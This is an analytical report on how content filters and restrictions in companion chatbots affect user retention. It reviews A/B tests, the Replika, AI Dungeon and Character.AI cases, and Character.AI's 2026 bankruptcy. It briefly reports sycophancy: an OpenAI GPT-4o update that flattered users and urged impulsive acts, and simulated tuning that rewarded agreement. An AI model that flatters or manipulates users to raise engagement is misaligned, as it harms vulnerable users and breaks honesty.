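Many users also have more than one reason to use a chatbot. In Zhang and colleagues' study, 180 of the 331 people still using chatbots at the follow-up described more than one type of use. The share may be lower among users in general, since people with a single use may have been more likely to stop during the year.

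General-purpose chatbots are more like Reddit in this respect. Some of Lee and colleagues' participants had begun with job applications or creative writing, and could keep using the chatbot as an assistant after losing the romance. The company's retention figure would still include such a person, even if the relationship had ended.

### Transferring causes instead of percentages

Someone who accepts these differences could still argue that three patterns from the Reddit studies should hold for companion chatbots, even if the percentages do not: people leave when they lose content they value, they go where a good substitute is available, and heavy users react most. None of these patterns obviously requires the content to come from a human.

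The first pattern, that people leave when they lose something they valued, has the strongest support, from both the subreddit bans and the browser experiment. It can also apply to chatbot users, but only if they wanted the blocked replies. Users who found those replies unpleasant should be more likely to stay after the filter is added. A forecast therefore has to separate users who sought romantic replies from those who merely received them.

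Substitutes also affect whether users leave in both settings, but the result may differ. On Reddit, the nearest substitute was sometimes another subreddit, which limited the site's losses. When an app filters all its characters, the nearest unfiltered substitute belongs to a competitor. Substitutes could therefore increase the app's losses, unless attachment or a stored history keeps users there.

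The claim about heavy users is the weakest. On Reddit, heavy use of the banned community was associated with leaving, but heavy use of the site as a whole was associated with staying. In a companion app, one person's nightly romantic chats can be heavy use of both the filtered content and the app as a whole. Zhang and colleagues' results suggest that heavy users tend to stay when nothing in particular happens, but don't show what they do after a filter is introduced.

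A better measure is the share of a person's use that the filter would affect, which an app could calculate from its logs. It resembles how users split their activity between banned and other subreddits, which helped Tessa and colleagues predict who left. Suppose one user receives 600 replies a week and another receives 60, and the filter would block 30 for each. The first would lose 5% of their replies, while the second would lose half. The Reddit evidence suggests that the lighter user is more likely to leave.

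This supports a prediction about which users are most likely to leave, but not about how many will. The published net effects of bans range from no significant loss to about 14 percentage points, and a filter's effect could fall outside that range in either direction. Net attrition could be below zero if the filter keeps users whom unwanted advances would have driven away. It could be well above 14 points if most exposed users came for the blocked replies and can get them from a rival. Egami and Hartman's weaker assumption is therefore doubtful even for predicting the direction of the effect across all exposed users. It is safer for users who sought the blocked replies, because the filter gives them no relief. They would stay mainly because of their attachment to the character, their other uses of the app and the history they have stored there.

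## What randomised tests on chatbots show

The most direct way to find out whether people stay in a filtered companion app is to filter some users' chats, leave others' alone and count how many in each group remain. Companies routinely run such comparisons, called A/B tests. They randomly assign users to versions of a product, so the groups should differ only in the version they receive, and nobody has to construct a matched control group afterwards. But companies publish few of the results, and most published tests changed how the chatbot was trained or instructed, not what a filter blocked.

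### Chai's five chatbots

Chai is an app whose users talk to characters designed to act as friends, mentors or fictional figures. Its developer, Chai Research, ran the test that most closely addresses the managers' question. In *Safer Conversational AI as a Source of User Delight*, Lu, Korshuk and colleagues (2023) assigned separate groups of new users to five versions of the chatbot and counted how many returned 30 days after signing up. All five versions were built on GPT-J 6B, a language model with 6 billion parameters, which is small by current standards.

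Chai lets users rewrite a reply they don't like, and the company trained three of the versions on these edits. For one of them, it first discarded every edit that OpenAI's moderation tool flagged as hateful, sexual or violent. The researchers then took 10,000 replies from each version and used a different classifier to estimate the probability that each reply was safe. A version's safety score is the average of these probabilities.

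| Version | Training | Safety score | 30-day retention compared with the baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | Novels and other literature | 50.5% | – |
| Safer baseline | The same, then safer literature | 60.0% | +13.7% |
| Filtered edits | Safer baseline, then only the safe user edits | 70.2% | +20.6% |
| Unfiltered edits | Safer baseline, then all user edits | 45.7% | +27.6% |
| Unfiltered edits with moderation | The same, plus a separate moderation layer | 62.2% | +34.5% |

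The last column is a relative measure. If both versions had started with the same number of users, the moderated version would have kept 1,345 for every 1,000 the baseline kept. Lu and colleagues do not report what share of users the baseline kept.

The version with the lowest safety score kept more users than three safer versions, apparently because it had been trained on everything users wrote.

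### The two cleanest comparisons

Most pairs of versions differ in more than their safety. The safer baseline, for example, had extra training as well as cleaner text, and either could explain its 13.7% gain. Two pairs are easier to interpret:

- **Adding a moderation layer to the same model.** Retention rose from 127.6 to 134.5 on a scale where the baseline is 100, a gain of about 5%.
- **Training on filtered edits instead of all edits.** Retention was 120.6 instead of 127.6, a loss of about 5%.

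The moderation layer is a separate check, while filtering the training data is a form of safety tuning. Compared with the safer baseline, training on filtered edits raised retention by 6% and training on all edits raised it by 12%. Some of that difference may come from the amount of data rather than its content, because discarding the unsafe edits also left the model with fewer examples to learn from. This makes it harder to conclude that moderation filters keep users while safety tuning drives them away.

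If the gain from the moderation layer is real, the layer kept more users than it drove away. This is plausible on an app where a small model may make unwanted insults or sexual advances. But Lu and colleagues did not separate users by what they wanted from the app, so a gain among some could hide a loss among others.

A 5% relative gain in retention can also represent very different numbers of people. Suppose 2,000 new users join each version. The version with the moderation layer would keep 10 more users than the baseline if the baseline keeps 10% of its users, and 40 more if the baseline keeps 40%.

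### What the Chai test leaves open

Lu and colleagues do not report group sizes or margins of error, so a reader cannot tell whether a 5% difference is more than chance. They describe the groups as mutually exclusive but do not say that they assigned users at random or that all five groups started on the same dates. The paper also looks unfinished, because it gives the average reply length as "X tokens", an unfilled placeholder.

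The paper does not make clear whether the moderation layer checked users' messages or the chatbot's replies, and only a check on replies would be an output filter. The paper refers twice to rejecting unsafe "user responses", which would mean the layer checked users' messages. Elsewhere, however, it describes safety layers as systems that reject a chatbot's unsafe output. The score that rose from 45.7% to 62.2% measures the chatbot's replies, but either kind of check could have raised it, because a chatbot that receives fewer provocative messages may write fewer provocative replies.

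The paper also doesn't describe what users saw after a rejection, so the layer may have been as hard to notice as the browser extension that hid toxic posts.

None of the five versions tested was heavily moderated, although the abstract says that heavy-handed moderation seems to do harm. That claim appears to rest on the filtered-edits version, which had the highest safety score and kept fewer users than the moderated version. But the filtered-edits version had no moderation layer and was trained on different data. A comparison of five differently trained chatbots also cannot establish Lu and colleagues' conclusion that a safety score between 62.2% and 70.2% is best for retention. The moderated version's safety score suggests that its moderation layer was permissive. A filter that blocked all romantic and sexual replies would probably intervene far more often.

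For the managers of an existing app, the biggest limitation is that every participant was new. New users of a moderated app have never known it without the filter, whereas established users lose something from a character they already know. The Chai result is therefore much better evidence of how a filter might affect people who join later than of how it might affect the app's 10,000 current users.

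### Choosing replies that keep people talking

A second Chai study is stronger, although it did not test safety. In *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users*, Irvine, Boubert and colleagues (2023) had the chatbot draft four replies to each message. A second model scored the drafts, and the user saw only the highest-scoring one.

The researchers trained three scoring models on users' past behaviour. The first predicted whether the user would continue the conversation, the second whether the user would accept the reply without pressing a button for another, and the third whether both would happen. They then compared chatbots using each model with a chatbot that had no scoring model, with at least 10,000 new users per group.

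| What the scoring model predicted | Change in conversation length | Change in 30-day retention |
|---|---|---|
| The user continues | +23.6% | +12.1% (±4.4) |
| The user accepts the reply | +3.6% | +24.7% (±4.5) |
| Both | +16.8% | +30.3% (±4.5) |

This system works much like an output filter, except that it removes the replies users are likely to dislike. An app can therefore screen replies without necessarily losing users.

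Conversation length was a poor guide to retention. The model that predicted acceptance barely lengthened conversations but raised retention twice as much as the model that predicted continuation. An operator that used conversation length to evaluate a filter could therefore misjudge how many users would leave.

The gain in retention also grew over the 30 days, roughly in proportion to the logarithm of the number of days, so a one-week test would have found a smaller benefit. If a filter's effect grows in the same way, a short test would understate it, though no one has measured this for a filter.

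Irvine and colleagues also found that when they slowed the chatbot's replies by one second, conversations became 3% shorter, and a two-second delay made them 6% shorter. An output filter that checks each reply before releasing it could put people off by adding delay, even if it never blocked anything.

Irvine and colleagues' margins of error, about 4.5 points, help in judging the earlier Chai test, where the moderation layer's gain was 6.9 points over a baseline of 100. Their paper does not define these margins. If they are standard errors, and Lu and colleagues used groups of similar size, chance could easily have produced the 6.9-point gain. If they are 95% intervals, the gain is probably real.

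### How often a filter intervenes

In *Recipes for Safety in Open-domain Chatbots*, Xu, Ju and colleagues (2020) at Facebook tested output filters more directly, but did not measure retention. They added several filters to BlenderBot, a chatbot designed for open-ended conversation. When a filter flagged the user's message or the chatbot's reply, the chatbot changed the subject by suggesting a random harmless topic.

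Paid raters then read two conversations, one with a filtered chatbot and one with the original, and chose which chatbot they would rather talk to for a long time. If the filter made no difference, raters would choose the filtered chatbot about half the time.

| Filter | Share of replies it replaced in ordinary chat | Share of raters who preferred the filtered chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| Safety | 2.6% | 45% |
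| Safety, trained on attempts to provoke the chatbot | 0.3% | 47% |
| Sensitive topics | 8.0% | 37% |
| Safety and sensitive topics | 8.0% | 50% |
| Provocation-trained safety and sensitive topics | 4.8% | 51% |

Only the result for the sensitive-topics filter on its own differed significantly from an even split. That filter is the most relevant to a companion app because it covered sex, relationships and dating, along with politics, religion, drugs and medical advice. Xu and colleagues suggest that raters disliked it because it intervened about three times as often as the safety filter.

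The explanation is reasonable, but the results do not fit it well. Combining the safety and topic filters led to just as many interventions (8.0%), yet raters showed no preference against that chatbot, and the researchers say they are unsure why. The topic filter also caught only 32% of test messages in its category for sex and relationships, the subject that matters most here.

The safety filters made the chatbot much safer, with little apparent downside. When people tried to provoke it, independent judges rated 55% of the original chatbot's replies as acceptable, compared with 94.4% with the filter trained on provocations. This filter replaced only three in 1,000 replies during ordinary chat, so most users would rarely have encountered it.

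A rater reading a stranger's conversation has no companion character, chat history or subscription to lose. The experiment can therefore show that a filter makes a chatbot less appealing to an onlooker, but not whether an attached user would leave.

### How a refusal is worded

Xu and colleagues also trained versions of BlenderBot to respond safely without a separate filter. One gave a bland apology when a conversation became unsafe, and 40% of raters preferred it to the original, significantly fewer than half. Another changed the subject, and 46% preferred it to the original, which was not significantly different from half. The researchers concluded that changing the subject was more engaging, but they did not compare the two versions directly, and the six-point gap could be due to chance.

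*Let Them Down Easy!* provides a fuller comparison. Its 480 participants, all in the United States, each judged eight replies from a chatbot. The researchers supplied the request and a motive for making it, either harmless or malicious, and varied how the chatbot responded. It could answer in full or avoid doing so in one of four ways:

- a flat refusal, such as "I can't answer that"
- a refusal that gave a reason
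- an offer of related, safer information
- partial compliance, meaning a general answer that left out usable details and never said it was refusing.

Participants liked full answers best, even when their assigned motive was malicious. Flat refusals got the worst ratings for helpfulness, satisfaction and willingness to use the chatbot again. Partial compliance lowered positive ratings less than half as much as a flat refusal did. Refusals with a reason were rated slightly higher than offers of other information, and both were rated between full answers and flat refusals.

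In a companion app, the closest equivalent to partial compliance might be a character who steers a romantic scene elsewhere while staying in role. That design is promising to test, but the study provides little evidence that it would work. The requests it tested concerned offensive language, dangerous or sensitive topics, false information and privacy, and none of the participants had a relationship with the chatbot. The study also recorded participants' opinions but didn't track whether they came back.

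Repetition might also change the result. *Beyond the Single Turn* (2026), a study of people seeking mental-health support from chatbots, argues that the experience of being refused starts before the conversation and develops during it. A vague reply that seems tactful once could irritate people or seem dishonest by the tenth time. *Let Them Down Easy!* could not detect this because participants saw each way of refusing only once.

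The researchers also examined nine language models and found that they used partial compliance, the approach participants preferred, less often than other kinds of refusal. Reward models, which score replies during training, often ranked it lowest. An operator that relies on a general-purpose model's default refusals may therefore give users one of the less popular kinds.

### From one refusal to a lost user

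*RAW* (2026) proposes a way to connect refusals with what users do next, without running an experiment. The method uses a company's existing chat logs to compare requests with similar content and risk scores, some of which the chatbot refused and some of which it answered. It treats refusal among these requests as if it were random, and measures whether the user carries on.

That assumption is easiest to defend when the chatbot's decisions are inconsistent. It is harder to defend when the filter processes the whole conversation, because a long argument or a change of mood could make both a refusal and the end of the chat more likely. The method would then attribute the end of some chats to the refusal when they were about to end anyway.

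The method also measures whether people leave a conversation, not whether they leave the app. A user might close the chat after a refusal and return the next morning. Irvine and colleagues' results are a reason not to infer one from the other, since their largest gain in conversation length came with their smallest gain in retention.

*RAW* cites an earlier finding that about 45% of long-term departures from a chatbot followed a single failure to make progress, and 90% followed three or fewer. These figures count only people who left. Without knowing how many failures the remaining users had put up with, we can't tell how many of the departures the failures caused, so the figures may overstate how many users refusals drive away.

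### OpenAI's tests of a more agreeable model

The best-known A/B test of a chatbot's manner concerns flattery. On 25 April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI began withdrawing it three days later.

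OpenAI had tested the update on a small number of users before releasing it. The tests measured thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, preferences between pairs of replies, and patterns of use. The results were good, so OpenAI released the update even though some of its expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off.

*What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, a New York Times investigation (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), also reports that people who received this version in the tests were more likely to come back daily. It cites four OpenAI employees and does not give the size of the increase. The most vocal users complained immediately after the release.

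The complaints do not prove that the test was wrong about retention, because the users who complained may be a small minority and people can return every day to something that is bad for them. OpenAI's mistake was in what it measured, and it admits that its A/B tests lacked the right signals to detect sycophancy. The developer of a companion app could make the same mistake in reverse by removing a useful restriction because fewer people came back each day.

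OpenAI's next major model, GPT-5, released in August 2025, validated users less and pushed back against delusional thinking. Some users found it cold. In October, Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, told employees that the safer version wasn't connecting with users, and an accompanying memo set a goal of increasing daily active users by 5% before the end of the year.

That 5% was a target for growth, not the number of users the safer model had lost. Turley also wrote that OpenAI was facing the greatest competitive pressure in its history. The investigation reports no experiment that compared retention under GPT-5 and GPT-4o.

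Both episodes support the view that making a chatbot more agreeable can bring people back more often, and they make it plausible that making it less warm has the opposite effect. But both involved changes to a chatbot's tuning, so they provide no estimate of the effect of a filter that leaves most replies unchanged.

### Retention tests in 2026

Slingshot AI, which develops a mental-health support chatbot called Ash, published two retention studies in 2026. In the earlier one, *SAGE*, Zhu, Smyth and colleagues (2026) used eight rounds of testing, each about 48 hours long, to revise the standing instructions that guide Ash's conversations. In each round, they tested up to three new sets against the current one and measured how many users returned the next day. They adopted the best performer only if it did no worse on checks for safety violations and sycophancy.

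Multiplying the gains from each round gives a total increase of 29.4% in next-day retention. The researchers corrected this to 13.2% because the winning version in a test has usually had some luck as well as merit, so its measured gain tends to be too high. Only two of the eight rounds were conclusive on their own. Chai's 34.5% is the best of four results, so it may be too high for the same reason.

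This is evidence that a company can improve retention while holding its chatbot to safety limits. It does not show how much those limits reduce retention, because Slingshot AI did not test the same instructions with and without the limits.

The later study, *Optimizing Sparse Outcomes Through Dense Behavioral Signals via Value-Guided Preference Distillation* (Zhu, Cahn and colleagues, 2026), changed the model itself. It trained Ash to favour replies that a second model associated with 26 signals, such as users gaining an insight, expressing appreciation or coming back. The retrained version was compared with the existing one for three weeks, with about 6,700 users in each group. Retention was 2.15 percentage points higher with the retrained version after one day and 2.60 points higher after seven. Slingshot AI kept its safety checks in place throughout, so the test again measured the effect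 of tuning.

Before the live test, the researchers tried other goals on simulated users. Rewarding the chatbot only for getting users to agree with it produced 95% of the retention gain predicted from using all 26 signals. But the simulated users wrote shorter messages and showed fewer signs of distress, which the researchers interpret as users revealing less rather than feeling better. They did not release single-goal versions like this one because of the risk to vulnerable users.

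The 95% is therefore a prediction about simulated people. The researchers had checked their simulations against 16 live experiments, and the simulations matched the experiments on whether retention rose or fell in 86% of the comparisons where both showed a significant change. They trust the simulations to rank different versions of a chatbot, but not to predict how many users each would keep.

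## What happened when AI Dungeon, Replika and Character.AI restricted chats

Companies have already imposed restrictions on real users, and these cases might seem a better guide than tests on simulated users. AI Dungeon filtered its stories in 2021, Replika removed erotic role-play in 2023, and Character.AI stopped under-18s from chatting in 2025. OpenAI's withdrawal of GPT-4o from ChatGPT is a useful comparison.

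In each case the company changed the product for everyone affected at about the same time, so there was no similar group of unrestricted users to compare them with. The companies could still have tracked existing users through their logs, but most public evidence consists of complaints, ratings and traffic estimates.

| Case | What the company restricted | For whom | Where users went | Closest public figure to retention |
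|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Dungeon, April 2021 | Sexual content involving minors, with many false blocks | All players | NovelAI and similar tools, in unknown numbers | An app-store rating |
| Replika, February 2023 | Erotic role-play | All users, though some regained it in March | Mostly unknown | Forum posts that mention refunds |
| Character.AI, November 2025 | All open-ended chat | Under-18s | Rival platforms after earlier safeguards, according to its chief executive | His statement that the number of teenagers had already fallen |
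| GPT-4o, February 2026 | Access to one model | ChatGPT users | Mostly newer ChatGPT models | The share of users who still chose it each day |

### AI Dungeon's filter and its false blocks

AI Dungeon is a text game in which a language model continues the story the player writes. It had more than a million players six weeks after its launch in late 2019, according to Utah Business. Its developer, Latitude, used a model from OpenAI. Some players used the game to write private sexual fiction.

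In April 2021 Latitude began testing a system to block sexual content involving minors. It did not tell players in advance, Vice reported, and they found out when AI Dungeon flagged more of their stories. The system made obvious mistakes. For example, TechSpot reported that it blocked a sentence about turning on an "8-year-old laptop".

Until August, players could not continue if their text triggered OpenAI's filter. Latitude then began sending those requests to its own models so the story could continue, according to Techdirt's *Content Moderation Case Study*. Players whose text was wrongly flagged now got a different model instead of an interruption. Screen Rant later found that wrongly blocked stories seemed to be the exception.

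The public figures do not show how many players left AI Dungeon. Its Google Play rating fell from a high of 4.8 to 2.6, but an angry player can leave one star and keep playing. A WIRED report from May 2021, reproduced by the AI Incident Database, cites OpenAI's figure of more than 20,000 players a day, but there is no earlier or later figure to compare it with. Latitude declined to tell WIRED how many adventures contained sexual content, so outsiders also could not estimate how many users were exposed to the restrictions.

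Enthusiasts in online discussions usually say that most AI Dungeon players moved to NovelAI, HoloAI or KoboldAI, which offer similar AI-assisted storytelling. No count supports this claim. "Most players" may mean most of the people who wrote adult fiction and talked about it online, a much smaller group than everyone who played.

Even a reliable count of departures would not isolate the effect of the filter, because some players might have left over privacy even if the filter had never made a mistake. Players were angry that Latitude's moderators could read their private stories. In the same month, Latitude learned of a security weakness that had let an outsider into its systems between 15 and 19 April, according to AI Dungeon's *2021 API Vulnerability*.

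AI Dungeon also differs from a companion app in what players stood to lose. They were attached to a story, which they could continue with another tool. A Replika user has a single companion, and a restriction can seem to change who that companion is.

### Replika without erotic role-play

In early February 2023, Replika stopped its companions from engaging in erotic role-play, which it had offered to subscribers. After that, companions answered sexual suggestions with "Let's do something we're both comfortable with", according to Tong's *What happens when your AI chatbot stops loving you back?*, a Reuters report from March 2023.

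The reason for the change is disputed. On 3 February, Italy's data protection authority had ordered Replika to stop processing Italians' data, citing reports that minors could reach sexual content. *Lessons From an App Update at Replika AI* (De Freitas, Castelo and colleagues, 2024) describes the removal as a response to that order. Replika's chief executive, Eugenia Kuyda, told Reuters that the two were unrelated. Because the order and the removal happened at about the same time, a fall in total users could include Italians who had lost access to the app.

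Replika told Reuters it had 2 million users, of whom 250,000 (one in eight) were paying. If only subscribers had used erotic role-play, the change directly affected at most those 250,000. But free users also reported that their companion's personality had changed, and De Freitas and colleagues cite an earlier estimate that about half of all users had a romantic relationship with their Replika. The share of users affected could therefore have been anywhere from a small minority to more than half, depending on how far the change reached beyond explicit scenes.

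Former employees and managers also disagree about how much the business depended on this content. Artem Rodichev, Replika's former head of AI, who now runs another chatbot company, told Reuters that Replika had embraced sexual role-play after realising it could increase subscriptions. Kuyda disputed his claim that Replika had used sex to attract users.

On 24 March, seven weeks after the Italian order, Replika's parent company, Luka, let people who had joined before 1 February return to the earlier version of their companion, which allowed erotic role-play. The reversal suggests that managers considered the backlash damaging, but it does not show that many subscribers had cancelled, because managers may also respond to publicity or to users in distress.

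Luka could use its own records to compare users who joined just before and just after the cut-off date. People who joined in the last days of January could get the feature back, while those who joined a few days later could not. If the two groups were otherwise alike, a difference in how long they stayed would be evidence of the restriction's effect. However, the earlier group had also experienced the removal, and news coverage may have changed who signed up in February.

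Later figures show that Replika survived. The investment research firm Sacra estimates its revenue at $24 million to $30 million a year, with about 2 million monthly active users. In 2023, 250,000 subscribers paying $69.99 a year would have brought in about $17.5 million. We can't calculate a retention rate from these numbers, because new customers may have replaced old ones. The monthly figure also isn't comparable with the 2 million that Replika reported in 2023, which was a total.

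### What 12,793 forum posts can show

De Freitas and colleagues collected all 12,793 posts that 3,784 people wrote in January and February 2023 in subreddits with "replika" in their names. They used software to classify each post as positive, negative or neutral, and compared the daily numbers before and after 3 February.

| Posts per day | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| All posts | 93 | 374 | 4.0 times as many |
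| Negative posts | 23 | 141 | 6.2 times as many |
| Positive posts | 24 | 60 | 2.5 times as many |

Much of the rise in negative posts came from the forums being busier, but the mood also changed markedly. Negative posts rose from about 25% to 38% of all posts, while positive ones fell from about 26% to 16%. This shift did not happen over the same dates in 2022 or after a different Replika update in June 2023, so neither the season nor updates in general explain it.

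The software's labels need some care, because many of the posts it labelled joyful were ironic, nostalgic or expressions of loyalty to the old companion. The researchers also read 100 posts it labelled sad, of which 60 linked the sadness to changes in the user's Replika and 40 described losing the companion altogether.

Posts mentioning mental health problems rose from 4 to 63, or from 0.13% to 0.65% of the total. The increase is a reason to take the distress seriously, although such posts remained rare.

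None of this measures retention, because users who post angrily may keep using the app, and those who cancel without posting don't appear in the data. Activity in r/The_Donald also rose briefly after Reddit quarantined it, then declined.

The study's closest measure of attrition is the number of posts containing the word "refund", which rose from 3 to 321. If each of the 321 posts came from a different subscriber who then cancelled, 0.13% of the 250,000 subscribers would have left. But some of the people who posted may have wanted a refund and stayed, and many subscribers who cancelled may never have posted, so the true loss could be smaller or many times larger.

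The 3,784 people who posted are equal to about 1.5% of the number of subscribers. They were probably more attached than most, since they had joined a forum about their companion. The study also ends in February, so it does not show whether the mood recovered when Luka restored the feature, or whether people who had left came back.

Annual subscriptions would also have delayed some of the effect, and lifetime subscribers had nothing to renew. De Freitas and colleagues give the discounted prices as about $70 for an annual subscription and $300 for a lifetime one.

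### When the companion seems like someone else

De Freitas and colleagues also tried to explain why the reaction was so strong. They first surveyed 101 people from Replika forums, who rated their Replika above a close friend for closeness, support and satisfaction, but below a close family member. Participation was voluntary, so the sample probably over-represents devoted users.

A second survey asked 120 Replika users to imagine losing various things for good. On a scale of 0 to 100, their expected mourning was 64 for their Replika, 75 for a pet and 47 for a favourite brand. But they expected losing Replika to be no more disappointing than losing a favourite app or car.

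Users who grieve for a changed companion do not always leave. Travis Butterworth, a Replika user whom Tong interviewed, was still talking to his companion weeks after the change, and sometimes saw glimpses of how she used to be. Hope that the old companion will return can keep a grieving user on the app, at least for a while. That user counts as retained, even though the relationship has worsened.

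The researchers then tested whether a loss of perceived identity could produce this grief. They asked 320 users of companion apps to imagine that an update had either left their companion unchanged or made it cold and uninterested in deep conversation. Half of each group also read that the company would let users return to the original version. The average expected mourning, again out of 100, was as follows:

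| Imagined update | No way back | Option to restore the old version |
|---|---|---|
| Companion unchanged | 8 | 16 |
| Companion becomes cold | 51 | 39 |

When a companion had turned cold, the option to go back reduced mourning by about 12 points, but mourning remained far higher than for an unchanged companion. When nothing had changed, the same offer doubled mourning, though from a low level. The researchers suggest that the offer made people suspect a hidden change. A restore button may therefore not cancel the effect of an unpopular update.

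Participants who thought the companion had lost its identity also valued the app less. This supports identity loss as one explanation for the Replika reaction, but everyone in the experiment responded to an imagined update. Most saw their own companion as a friend and did not pay for it, unlike the subscribers who lost erotic role-play. The study did not track whether anyone stopped using an app.

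A further experiment with 302 users found that even improvements can disturb a relationship. Participants who imagined that their companion had become better at understanding language and emotion rated the change in its identity at 46, compared with 18 for an unchanged companion. The rating rose to 57 when the improved companion could also talk to thousands of people and love hundreds of them at once.

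Companies often introduce safety measures along with a new model. These results suggest that the new model may make some users feel they have lost a companion, even if the filter never blocks one of their conversations. If they leave, someone comparing user counts before and after the change would attribute their departure to the filter.

### Moving a companion to another app

Whether users move a lost companion to another service may depend on whether they think it can exist outside the original app. Lai (2026), in *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human*, summarises research by Banks on the closure of Soulmate, another companion app. Users who saw their companion as portable tried to recreate it on a different service, while those who thought it existed only on Soulmate were more likely to grieve as if it had died.

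Both groups had to stop using Soulmate. After a filter, a third response is possible, because the altered companion is still there.

Replika's users could also turn to each other. On a forum about the change, Butterworth met a woman who was mourning her own chatbot, and the two began writing role-play together. We can't tell from one case how common this is, but it shows that a person can replace a companion chatbot with another human as well as with a rival app. An operator that looked only at competitors' downloads would miss this.

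### Character.AI grew with a filter in place

Character.AI is a counterexample to the idea that filters drive people away, because it grew quickly while barring pornographic content for all or most of that time. According to Tong, visits to its site rose within several months from fewer than 10,000 to 65 million in January 2023. De Freitas and colleagues later cited 28 million active users. Tong reported that the company had recently removed pornographic content, while a spokesperson said it had never supported such material.

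Most of those users therefore joined a service that was already filtered, so like the new users in Chai's experiment, they had no unfiltered companion to lose. Their arrival shows that a restricted app can attract a large audience, but it doesn't show how many people left because of the restriction or how fast an unrestricted version would have grown.

Visits to Character.AI's website fell in June 2023, but some visitors had apparently switched to the company's mobile app rather than leaving the service. Similarweb, which estimates web traffic, found that 4.2 million people in the United States were using the app, more than making up for the dip.

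Character.AI had about 20 million monthly users by October 2025, according to *After teen death lawsuits, Character.AI will restrict chats for under-18 users*. That is 8 million fewer than the earlier figure of 28 million, but the two figures came from different reports and may not count activity in the same way. If the number of users did fall, there are several possible causes, including competition and changes to the product.

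### Character.AI's restrictions on teenagers

In October 2024, on the day a family sued over the death of 14-year-old Sewell Setzer III, Character.AI announced changes intended to keep minors out of sexual conversations, according to eWeek's *Character.AI to Ban Romantic AI Chats for Minors*. More changes for under-18s followed in 2025.

Karandeep Anand, then Character.AI's chief executive, gave the clearest statement about how the changes affected use. In an October 2025 interview with The Verge, he said that "our under 18 user base did shrink" after the changes earlier that year, and that those users had gone to less safe platforms.

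Anand had access to the company's data, so the first half of his statement deserves some weight. But he gave no numbers, and the company relied on the ages users reported. Users who turned 18 also left the count of minors. Without a comparison group, his remark at best describes total attrition, including users who would have left anyway.

The claim about where users went after leaving is weaker, because a company's records do not normally show which service a former user turns to next. Anand also had a reason to stress the risk of users moving to less responsible platforms, since he wanted tougher rules for the whole industry. He told TIME that such a move would be sad, and that he welcomed a proposed national ban on companion chatbots for minors.

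In late October 2025, Character.AI announced that it would end open-ended chat for under-18s. It first limited them to two hours a day, then began removing their access to it on about 25 November. These users could still read old conversations and use features such as short videos with AI characters.

Like members of a banned subreddit, these users kept access to the rest of the platform, but Anand acknowledged to The Verge that people spent a much smaller share of their time on Character.AI's other features than on chat. The Reddit evidence about members who used little else on the site suggests that many of these users would leave, though this is an inference rather than a measured result.

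The total number of users would have been a poor way to detect minors leaving. Anand said that fewer than 10% of users reported being under 18, which is fewer than 2 million of the roughly 20 million monthly users. If half of 2 million minors had left, the total would have fallen by only 5%, a drop that new adult users or ordinary seasonal change could have hidden. The actual number of minors was also uncertain, because the company had not yet introduced its new system for estimating age.

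Traffic data from outside the company do not show what the excluded users did after the ban. Jones's *Teens are upset that they can’t speak to Character.AI chatbots anymore* gives Similarweb's estimate that 52% of Character.AI's US visitors were aged 18 to 24, compared with 26% of ChatGPT's. Similarweb also estimated that Character.AI's visitors averaged 26 visits a month each. Both estimates describe the audience before the ban, and Similarweb did not report under-18s separately.

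The ban also has no clear start date. Jones reports that some of the heaviest teenage users could still have chats of up to an hour for several more weeks. A 30-day retention figure starting on 25 November would count them as active while they still had some access. Starting in October would avoid this, but would include the effect of the two-hour limit.

Anand seems to have expected some users to leave. "If it means some users churn, then some users churn," he told TIME. The quote shows that he was willing to lose users, but not how many he expected to lose.

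In the 2026 bankruptcy case, state attorneys general said that Character.AI held the chat histories of more than 21 million American accounts, including 2.1 million belonging to minors (Dupré, 2026, *Bankrupt Chatbot Startup Looking to Sell Troves of Child Data*). These were stored accounts, so the figure doesn't show how many minors were still using the service a year after the ban.

### Why the bankruptcy does not measure the filter's effect

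Character.AI filed for bankruptcy on 12 October 2026, less than a year after the chat ban. In *An Update on Character.ai*, the company blamed legal, regulatory and operational difficulties. Its finances suggest a problem that began before the ban, so the restriction may not have ruined the business.

Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Files for Chapter 11 in Delaware* (2026) gives figures from a court declaration by Colin Adams, who was chief executive by then. The monthly averages for January to August 2026 are his totals divided by eight.

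| Amount per month | US dollars |
|---|---|
| Spending on computing, 2024 | 13.8 million |
| Spending on computing, 2025 | 10 million |
| Spending on computing, January to August 2026 | About 7 million |
| Salaries and benefits, January to August 2026 | About 2.5 million |
| Highest revenue in any month | 5.3 million |

In 2025 computing alone cost nearly twice as much as the company earned in its best month. Even if it had earned that much every month in 2026, computing and salaries would have exceeded revenue by about $4 million a month, before legal costs. Keeping every teenager would have closed that gap only if they had brought in far more than they cost.

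A chatbot company can lose less money when users leave, because every conversation uses computing power and a free user who generates little advertising income may cost more than they bring in. Fewer users may account for some of the fall in computing costs after 2024, but Adams attributed the savings to cheaper hardware and a switch to openly available models. The spending figures don't show how much each cause contributed.

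Families sued Character.AI over harm they said its chatbots had caused to their children, so some of its legal costs came from conversations that the later restrictions were meant to prevent. Stronger safeguards from the start might have lost the company users but saved it money. Koebler (2026), in *Character.ai's Bankruptcy Documents Show the Economics of AI Don't Work*, reports that the company considered its business unsustainable even without the legal problems.

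Users also had other reasons to leave. The company introduced advertising in mid-2025 and in-app purchases in early 2026. 404 Media's *‘Lobotomized’* describes a revolt over advertisements, usage limits, a smaller choice of models and frustrating safety rules. The switch to cheaper models may also have made familiar characters seem different, and changes of this kind disturbed participants in De Freitas and colleagues' experiments.

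The bankruptcy does not prove that the restrictions were harmless, either. They may have driven away many users, possibly including some subscribers. Subscription revenue peaked at $2.8 million a month and at other times was below $1 million. Nobody can attribute the difference to a particular change without the dates of those highs and lows and a record of which users stopped paying.

Character.AI was still running in early December 2026. Smirks and Pangs, a company owned by a fund of the investment firm Octave Advisors, won the bankruptcy auction for the platform. *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026) values the bid at more than $32 million, and The News International's *Character.ai sells app and ongoing business for $24.7M cash in bankruptcy auction* (2026) reports that $24.7 million of that is cash. Disney agreed to pay $20 million, mainly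 for a licence to some of Character.AI's technology.

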